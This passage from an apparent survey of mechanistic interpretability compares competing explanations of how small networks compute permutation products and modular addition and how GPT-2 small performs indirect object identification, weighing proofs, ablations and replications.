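Here $k_j$ is the position where $y$ puts card $j$, and $m_j$ is the position from which $x$ would have to pick it up for $z$ to be the answer. If $z$ is right, the two positions match for all five cards and the penalty is zero. If $z$ is wrong, they differ for at least two cards. The five differences add up to zero, so if the five values are distinct, at least one difference is positive and $z$ receives a penalty. The right answer therefore scores highest on every question.

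Both earlier observations follow from this account. The number a neuron adds depends only on where a card lands or comes from, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of the entries of $\rho$, as the matrix account requires. Neither property implies the other. The numbers 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would work just as well in the coset neuron as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, but they do not sum to zero, so they mix in a second representation. Trained networks do not contain such mixtures, and cosets alone do not explain why. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of numbers with both properties must come from a $\rho$-set.

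The new account also resolves the puzzle of the two 4×4 representations. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each pair. The smallest set for standard-sign has 10 vectors, so its circuit needs 100. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set gives the same order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues did not design their account to produce this order, but they knew it in advance, so the match was not a blind prediction.

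It is less clear how far the claim that the network multiplies matrices still holds. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product $\rho(xy)$ from the neurons, and the network failed without it. A likely reading is that the product is present in the neurons' combined activity, but that "multiplying matrices" describes the result better than the procedure, since the neurons compare positions along a line.

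### Testing an explanation with a proof

The first two accounts had also seemed convincing, so Wu and colleagues subjected theirs to an unusually demanding test, which Jason Gross and others had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is usually right without trying every input. Gross explained the reasoning in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Without any understanding of the network, proving 50% accuracy requires running it on half the inputs, and proving 100% requires running it on all of them. An explanation should make it possible to prove the same accuracy with less computation. The length of the proof measures how much the explanation compresses the network, and the gap between the proven accuracy and the true accuracy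 measures how faithful the explanation is. The time researchers spend finding the explanation does not count toward the proof's length.

For the permutation networks, the proof is a program. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's. Then it calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than the maximum difference, the real network must get the question right. The program doesn't assume that the explanation is true of the real network, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. With $\rho$-sets, symmetry reduces the computation. The score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the ideal network has the same lead on all 14,400 questions, and checking one of them is enough.

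Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Trying every question took 2.20 seconds per network on average, and the $\rho$-set proof took 0.75.

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every question | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| $\rho$-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| $\rho$-sets, the 55% of networks that fit the account | 91.7% |

The 50.4% is an average over networks with very different results. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights of the networks with a guarantee of zero and found that many departed from the account in one of two ways. In some, the vector $a$ was not the same for all the neurons. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, possibly because training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors were missing, and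 Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum. Excluding both groups raises the average to 91.7%, which shows that the account works where its conditions hold.

Nearly half the networks therefore remain unexplained, even though they do the task. The account also failed to fit 48% of the networks the team trained on permutations of four cards, and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

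The zero for cosets is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks. A tight guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a useless guarantee may only mean that the proof was poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary when they turned the coset account into a proof. They did try to improve the result, including by training extra networks without a bias, since the account does not mention one. Still, they were proposing a rival account, and a supporter of cosets might have written a better proof. The matrix account has no figure of its own in the table, presumably because it is hard to prove much about a step that the account leaves as a black box.

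The people who tested the explanations were not entirely independent of those who proposed them either. Gross advised the $\rho$-set project, and Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the matrix account, also helped write the paper that introduced the test. But anyone can check a guarantee, so its validity doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

The method has so far worked only on very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* applied it to one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors add up when a proof has to assume the worst case.

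### Why the interventions proved less than they seemed to

The coset account had passed all of its targeted interventions. Wu and colleagues tested how strongly this supported the account by repeating the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so a network can't be sorting its inputs by exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues have since proposed approximate cosets for modular addition. Each column is an average over 128 networks.

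| Intervention | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The networks without cosets reacted in the same direction every time. Some of these results were inevitable. Multiplication in $S_5$ depends on the order, so swapping the two inputs will break any network that has learned it, whatever its mechanism. The surprising result about the absolute value also has a general explanation. $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ is equal to $(u+|u|)/2$, and in these circuits the $u/2$ parts cancel out across neurons. Replacing ReLU with $|u|$ therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a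 network that is already right more confident. This effect is not specific to cosets, although Stander and colleagues had presented it as something that the matrix account fails to predict.

An intervention can support one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. The experiments did test the coset account, which would have been in serious trouble if reversing both signs had ruined the network. But the results also fit any other account with the same cancelling structure. The ablations in *A Toy Model of Universality* have a similar weakness, because removing the activity associated with a representation also disrupts the cosets. Each team tested whether its own explanation was wrong in general, but not whether it was better than the best available rival. Stander and colleagues have stronger evidence for cosets in the discrete values they found in neuron after neuron,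 which addition modulo 53 does not undermine.

### Later work, and how the case scores

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later analysed the training process in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation, and that its three lists of numbers line up in the way Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks. The proof covers a simplified case, with a squaring function in place of ReLU and training on every question. A full account of how the neurons combine is available only for groups in which order does not matter, which excludes $S_5$. The theorem supports the single-neuron half of the matrix account, but it does not show that the vectors must form a finite set that the permutations shuffle, which is where cosets come from.

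Not all researchers have adopted the joint account. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still presents representations and cosets as alternative ways a network might learn $S_5$. *Learning words in groups* (2025) extends the representation-theory approach to operations such as $x \cdot y \cdot x^{-1}$.

| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Nearly all the neurons take part | Confirmed |
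| Roles | Each neuron uses one representation, and its inputs are constant on cosets | Both claims confirmed; the matrix look-up table and matrix multiplication not replicated |
| Algorithm | The $\rho$-set circuit includes both observations and adds how neurons combine | Joined with a rival for 55% of the $S_5$ networks; open for the rest |
| Predictions | All the accounts predict correct answers, and the networks give them | Little tested, because the accounts rarely disagree about outputs |

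Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn on this task, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered theirs. A third team showed that both claims were too strong, even though the task has only 14,400 possible inputs. That team noticed the gaps in its own account only because it tried to prove a guarantee and failed.

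## Modular addition: several algorithms or one

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 if the hours run from 0 to 11. Like permutations, the hours form a group, but the order of the two inputs does not matter. Researchers usually choose a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113, and train and test small networks in the same way as for permutations. The "clock" and "pizza" accounts, both from 2023, suggested that networks can learn different algorithms even for a task this simple. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues proposed that both follow one template, and they later argued that the clock and the pizza had never been different mechanisms.

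### The clock

One way to add on a clock face is to turn both numbers into angles and add the angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, concluded that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 does this. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$. Here $p$ is the number of hours and $k$, the frequency, is how many times the hours wind around the circle. The network then combines the two points by multiplication:

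$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest when $c$ is right:

$$\text{score}(c)=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a 12-hour face with $k=1$, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). The multiplication gives (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

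With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using five frequencies at once. Numbers that are neighbours at one frequency are far apart at another, so only the right answer scores high at all five.

The formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the team replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The connections from the neurons to the scores used essentially ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The activity along each direction matched $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except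 those five lowered it by 70%.

Most of this evidence concerns the MLP's inputs and outputs. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons could produce the products in the formula, and the same gap remained in the matrix account of permutations.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. Attention can multiply its inputs only if its weights depend on them, so these networks learned the task by combining the two points some other way.

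According to the pizza account, the network averages the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies inside the circle, 0.87 from the centre in the direction of 7. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 7 + 7 and 0 + 2, have midpoints on the same line, which runs from 7 through the centre to 1. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

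To read off the answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. The direction of 7 is 210°, and twice that is 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. In the example, this approximation gives about 63° instead of 60°, which is close enough. The score is the clock's score times the midpoint's distance from the centre:

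$$\text{score}(c)=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is a weakness because the network cannot distinguish sums whose inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2. On a clock with a prime number of hours, no two hours are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the scores for those pairs are close to zero. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A clock network with three circles got every sum right, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

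The two accounts therefore predict different behaviour, which the accounts of permutations rarely did. Zhong and colleagues turned the difference into two measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether small changes to either input's embedding affect the scores in the same way, as averaging implies | 99.37% | 33.36% |
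| Distance irrelevance | How much the right answer's score varies among pairs the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

The team then trained networks with an "attention rate" between 0 (fixed attention) and 1 (normal attention). Networks tended to be pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks, which suggested that a wide enough network might become a pizza even with normal attention. After several attempts, the team found such a network, with a width of 1,024. They also saw a pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a clock network and then fade.

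These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. Those were 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and lists Zhong's paper among the evidence. The team's cutoff was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been close to circular, but Zhong's paper is still weaker evidence for a universal circle than *Beyond Neural Collapse* implies.

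### Inside the MLP

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a fixed-attention network double the angle. Each neuron responds to midpoints in a particular direction and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. A neuron that responds to midpoints in the direction of 7, for example, favours the answer 2. Any one neuron gives a crude signal, but with infinitely many, spread evenly over all directions $\phi$, their sum would be an integral with an exact value:

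$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each one acts like a rectangle in the usual method of estimating the area under a curve. The MLP is thus doing numerical integration. (The integral leaves out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which scales every neuron equally.)

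In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. The team also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error without running every input, an approach similar to the compact proofs for permutations. The limits were between 48% and 70%, which is low enough to show that the explanation captures something but far above the actual error. The explanation fits many trained networks well, but not all of them. The team trained 151 networks from different seeds, including the main one. In 100 of these, each neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides. In 54 of those 100, the neurons' directions were roughly evenly spread by the team's criterion.

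The team had expected the scores of its main network to follow the pizza formula, but that formula fit with $R^2 = 0.86$, while the clock formula reached 0.98. The clock formula fit better because most neurons also had a second, weaker wave with twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$, which helps most when the inputs are nearly opposite and the main signal is weakest. With $x=w(a-b)/2$, the pizza formula's extra factor $|\cos x|$ is roughly $0.64+0.42\cos 2x$, so subtracting the right amount of $\cos 2x$ leaves an almost constant factor, as in the clock formula.

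Zhong and colleagues had already noticed a term of this form, which they called an "accompanying pizza". They considered it unimportant in fully trained networks because accuracy without it was still 99.7%. But a term that hardly affects accuracy can still change the scores a lot.

A network that cannot multiply in its attention layer thus matched the clock formula slightly better than the transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found the clock, where the figure was 95%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a good fit is weak evidence, because each pure formula explains 81% of the variation in scores produced by the other. The 95% figure describes the transformer's output scores and is little evidence of how the transformer computed them.

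### One template for every network

McCracken and colleagues approached the disagreement more abstractly. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. On a clock face with 91 hours, if the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to an exact coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

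A prime number of hours has no factors except 1 and itself, so networks would need a looser version of a coset. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. On the 12-hour face, the neighbours of 2 at frequency 1 are 1 and 3. At frequency 5, neighbours are five hours apart, so the neighbours of 2 are 9 and 7. Only 2 belongs to both groups. They call this template the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and it has one approximate coset for each frequency the network uses.

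McCracken's team predicted logarithmic growth from a proof of how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. For addition modulo 59, their formula implies that five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by a tenth of the maximum possible score. This matches Yip's results, in which most networks had three to five main frequencies. When McCracken's team trained networks on a wide range of moduli, logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies.

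Networks with one hidden layer and "one-hot" inputs (a separate input line for each number, with no trained embedding) are an exception to this part of the pattern, because they learn all of the roughly $p/2$ possible frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found this drop but could not explain it.

In this first paper, the clock and the pizza are different circuits that implement the same abstract algorithm. The team makes a stronger claim in its next paper.

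### The same disc in both networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations* analyzed two of Zhong's own trained networks, a clock and a pizza. It examined the combined activity of all the neurons that shared a frequency, just before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong's version of the clock requires, the 3,481 possible pairs of inputs should have formed a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, the shape made by adding the two points, so the "clock" had the pizza's geometry. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation.

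This result carries more weight than the shared template because it is about identical weights, and a circle would have counted against the team.

They found a different shape in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks keep all four coordinates, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. For 8 and 6, the torus keeps (−0.5, −0.87, −1, 0), while the disc keeps only the sums, (−1.5, −0.87). The disc is a flattened torus. Flattening merges 9 + 3 with 8 + 2, which is why only the networks with a disc have trouble with opposite inputs.

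The team trained many more networks to see how common each shape is. The appendix reports 703 networks of each of four architectures, although the main text can be read as 703 in total. The team recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. Neurons that treat the two inputs alike respond most when $a=b$, which produces a disc, and neurons that treat them independently produce a torus. The team compared architectures using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance between fixed and normal attention was 0.0237, or 0.0181 when they used the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak. The appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons. The distance between either of these architectures and the side-by-side one was 0.17 to 0.21. The team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

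That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The theorem behind it assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$, which excludes the clock because the clock needs products of the two. The comparison of the newly trained networks relies on the same assumption to identify each neuron's preferred inputs, so it could not have revealed a clock. The evidence against the clock therefore comes from the two downloaded networks and from McCracken and colleagues, who found that sums of waves fit first-layer neurons very well across many training settings. An appendix also mentions that a few neurons in the normal-attention networks do carry a product term, so attention in those networks does a little multiplying.

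The architectures also still differ on Zhong's measures. By the same kind of statistical distance, fixed and normal attention were 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity and 0.208 apart on distance irrelevance. The paper nevertheless describes the two as "very close to each other under all metrics". It is right that individual networks overlap, so neither measure always identifies a network's architecture.

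Part of the disagreement is about what "clock" means. Zhong and colleagues placed the multiplication in the attention layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues had attributed it to attention and the MLP together and measured the angle sum in neurons after the ReLU. A disc before the ReLU contradicts Zhong's version for that network but is compatible with most of Nanda's evidence. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which add modulo 31, did produce clock-like scores, with a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, well above the 0.85 of Zhong's clock. Side-by-side networks also produce, through the torus, scores that hardly depend on the distance between the inputs.

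Neither Nanda's team nor Zhong's appears to have published a reply, and the old labels remain in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also cites McCracken's team as having unified the two.

### Does the template say anything new?

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem appears to unite the accounts only by being less specific. In the appendix with the main proof, McCracken and colleagues write that "all sinusoidal functions" satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets, so any neuron that follows a wave automatically responds to an approximate coset. Nanda's team had already described the waves and explained that they reinforce one another at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Clock and pizza networks both finish this way. The accounts differ over how the network combines $a$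 and $b$, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does not specify that step.

The team also broadened its idea as evidence came in. It had originally expected networks to use the exact theorem when the number of hours has factors. Early results looked promising, but networks often learned only one frequency that fitted, alongside others that did not. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron, so they widened the definition of a coset to include both. This is a normal part of research, but the data that prompted the change do not test the wider definition.

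Still, the template could have failed, because it would not describe a network that memorised a table of answers or one whose neurons each mixed many unrelated frequencies. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% for a large share of the training settings, though they had to add product terms in the later layers of transformers. With 66 hours, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. The theorem would lead one to expect this preference, which is not part of either the clock or the pizza account.

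The task itself doesn't force networks to work this way either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that neurons with randomly shifted waves can solve modular addition if there are enough of them, whatever their frequencies, even if they all share one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that very wide networks can also succeed with square waves instead of smooth ones. It is therefore a discovery about training that networks so often settle on a handful of smooth waves.

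The discovery is about the ingredients, though, and does not make the clock and the pizza the same procedure. The two formulas remain distinct under Sun and Toneva's strict criterion of equivalence. The template produces real agreement but loses some predictions. For example, the pizza formula predicts for which sums a network's output is least certain, and the template does not. The disc is better evidence that the networks have something specific in common.

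### How training produces the waves

Research on training dynamics has begun to explain why the same ingredients keep appearing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that add the two inputs before passing the sum to the neurons. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows faster the larger it already is, and the closer its output angle is to twice its input angle. Small early advantages compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. The paper proves this for a simplified case, with small initial weights and a squaring function in place of ReLU.

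The seed therefore determines which frequency wins in each neuron, but the competition gives all the neurons the same form. The result also supports the account of the MLP as numerical integration, because a team that shares no authors with Yip's found the same doubling of angles.

He et al. describe the final network as a majority vote. Each neuron's vote is biased by its own frequency and direction, and the biases mostly cancel when the neurons are varied enough. In the idealised case, false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$. On a 13-hour clock face, where 8 + 6 = 1, the network would give 3 (8 + 8) and 12 (6 + 6) about half as much support as the right answer. These peaks come from the squared version of the pizza algorithm's extra factor, so the algorithm's weakness still has some effect even when every frequency is present, as in these one-hot networks.

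### Multiplication and the wrong basis

Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, with none standing out. This "dense" spectrum suggested that the networks' algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret.

Nguyen traced the difference to the analysts' choice of coordinates. Multiplication modulo a prime can be turned into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. If a network works with exponents, its waves are regular when the numbers are sorted by exponent but look like noise in ordinary numerical order, which earlier researchers had used.

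Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same settings that Nanda's team had used for addition, and analysed it both ways:

| Result | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the spectrum (0 = even, 1 = all in one frequency) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Main frequencies | None | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy in one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

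This resolves the conflict unusually cleanly, because both descriptions are accurate for the same weights. The spectrum is dense in ordinary order, but the density results from that ordering. Nguyen found the same structure for ten different primes, and for about 80% of seeds with the prime 113.

Nguyen's evidence shows that the network adds exponents, but there is less support for the "clock" in the paper's title. Nguyen reports patterns in the weights and activations but no ablations, and does not measure whether the scores depend on the distance between the inputs. The evidence would look much the same if the network added the exponents using the "pizza" algorithm.

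### How the case scores

The teams behind these results are only partly independent. Lawrence Chan co-authored both the clock account and the numerical-integration account, and the two unifying papers have the same lead authors. Zhong's team and He's team share no authors with the others or with each other.

| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Separate groups of neurons handle a small number of frequencies | Confirmed, and refined: one-hot networks with a single hidden layer use every frequency |
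| Roles | Each neuron mainly follows one frequency | Confirmed by several teams |
| Roles | Attention multiplies the two inputs | Contradicted for one of Zhong's own clock networks; a few neurons elsewhere show weak multiplication |
| Algorithm | Clock and pizza are separate algorithms | Joined with a rival: both kinds of network can start from a disc, and a second frequency can give a pizza clock-like scores; open for networks without circular embeddings |
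| Algorithm | Multiplication needs a dense set of frequencies | Joined with a rival: the spectrum is dense in ordinary order and sparse in order of exponents |
| Predictions | Pizza networks struggle with nearly opposite inputs | Confirmed when only one circle remains, and refined: the second frequency largely makes up for the weakness |
| Predictions | The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus | Supported by the proposers' own tests, with the same one-hot exception |

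## Indirect object identification: what later teams confirmed and corrected

Researchers trained the permutation and addition networks to study how they work. GPT-2 small learned indirect object identification (IOI) incidentally, while training on ordinary web text. Anyone can download its weights, so later teams could test the first account of this behaviour on the same network.

In the earlier example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong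 one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. (Other teams report lower success rates for the same model, down to 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because they used other sentences or required the right name to beat every other word.)

### Twenty-six heads and three steps

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the parts of the model that do this, they worked backwards from the output, looking first for attention heads that directly affect it, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used a technique they called path patching, which replaces what one head sends to one chosen destination while all the other heads keep their normal outputs. The replacement comes from the same sentence with three unrelated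 names, so that no name repeats.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the circuit contains 26 of them:

| Class | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by using the previous-token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from John |
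| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if an experimenter removes the name movers |

Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads are "fuzzy", meaning that their attention is spread over other words as well.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about where the first "John" is and one about the name itself. To separate them, the team patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one signal was reversed or scrambled. The resulting logit difference was roughly

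$$2.31\,S_{\text{position}}+0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, unexpectedly started to do the same job.

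To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This is the study's best-known result, but another result in the study is a reason not to rely on it. A simpler circuit, with about half as many heads and no backup or negative heads, was more faithful to the full model, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's.

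The team therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit includes everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do the same damage to both. The 26-head circuit passed when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the simpler circuit did not. But when the team searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, it found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly on this test. Something outside the 26 heads evidently contributes when certain heads are missing. The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs destroyed the behaviour.

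### Recovering the circuit by other methods

Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, led the development of ACDC, an automated method published in 2023. It works backwards through a model, replaces the value carried by each connection with the value from another prompt, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. To evaluate the method, Conmy and his colleagues treated circuits that people had already found, including the one for IOI, as the correct answers.

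Miller and colleagues later showed that such a comparison can mislead. They tested ACDC and two other search methods on two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training. None of the three methods fully recovered the reference circuit, because it contained the connections that matter under zero ablation, while the methods used resample ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference was based on the same ablation as the methods. Wang's team and Conmy's team also used different ablations, so an imperfect match between their IOI circuits would not show that either was wrong.

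Four years after the original study, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a more independent check. It tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, using 2,048 pairs of prompts that differed in which name was repeated, and so in the right answer. For each subset, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of one prompt with their outputs from the other prompt, then checked whether the model now preferred the other prompt's answer. The smallest set that reliably switched the answer was three of Wang's four S-inhibition heads. Because the search did not depend on any assumption about what S-inhibition heads do, this is strong evidence that Wang's team had found the right place in the network.

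It is also narrower than the original circuit, because a few heads can be enough to switch the answer even though many others help produce it.

### What the negative heads are for

Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why two heads lower the score of the right name. They suggested that the heads make the model less confident in its predictions, since a confident mistake adds a lot to the training loss.

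McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the stronger of the two, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences. They found that its main role is to suppress copying. If earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, a model that copies too readily will predict "love", and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. In IOI sentences, the name movers copy "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary", even though it is the correct answer.

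The head's weights imply that, for 84.7% of the words in the model's vocabulary, attending to a word makes it one of the ten whose scores fall most. The team then tested the head's behaviour by removing everything it does except copy suppression. They kept only its negative effect on the attended word, and only for words the model was already likely to predict. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across web text. This is an unusually broad test for an explanation that grew out of a single task, but it doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly or weakly.

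Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. If an experimenter removes the name movers, nothing has copied "Mary", so the negative heads have nothing to suppress and the score recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and more when the name movers are gone. The team could not fully identify the signal the backup heads respond to. Removing the most obvious candidate, the direction that stands for the name in the model's output, had little effect on most of these heads.

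Wang's team had also guessed that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this part of the effect, but it might still explain the backup heads. The hedging theory has somewhat more support. Removing the head's direct effect on the output changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but McDougall's team warns that this may be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason for it.

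### How much the 87% depends on the measurement

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test and changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Remove heads at every word, even where the circuit includes them only at certain words | Lower |
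| Calculate the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single sentences instead of dividing one average by another | Much higher |

Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name. Others scored above 100%, meaning it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, so the version that removes connections at those words is arguably the fairest test of their claim. That version's median score was well over 100%.

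The circuit also fails to match the model on many individual sentences, even though it matches on average. Scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are partly an artefact, since the score divides by the full model's logit difference, which can be close to zero for a single sentence. But they do not explain the spread in the middle half.

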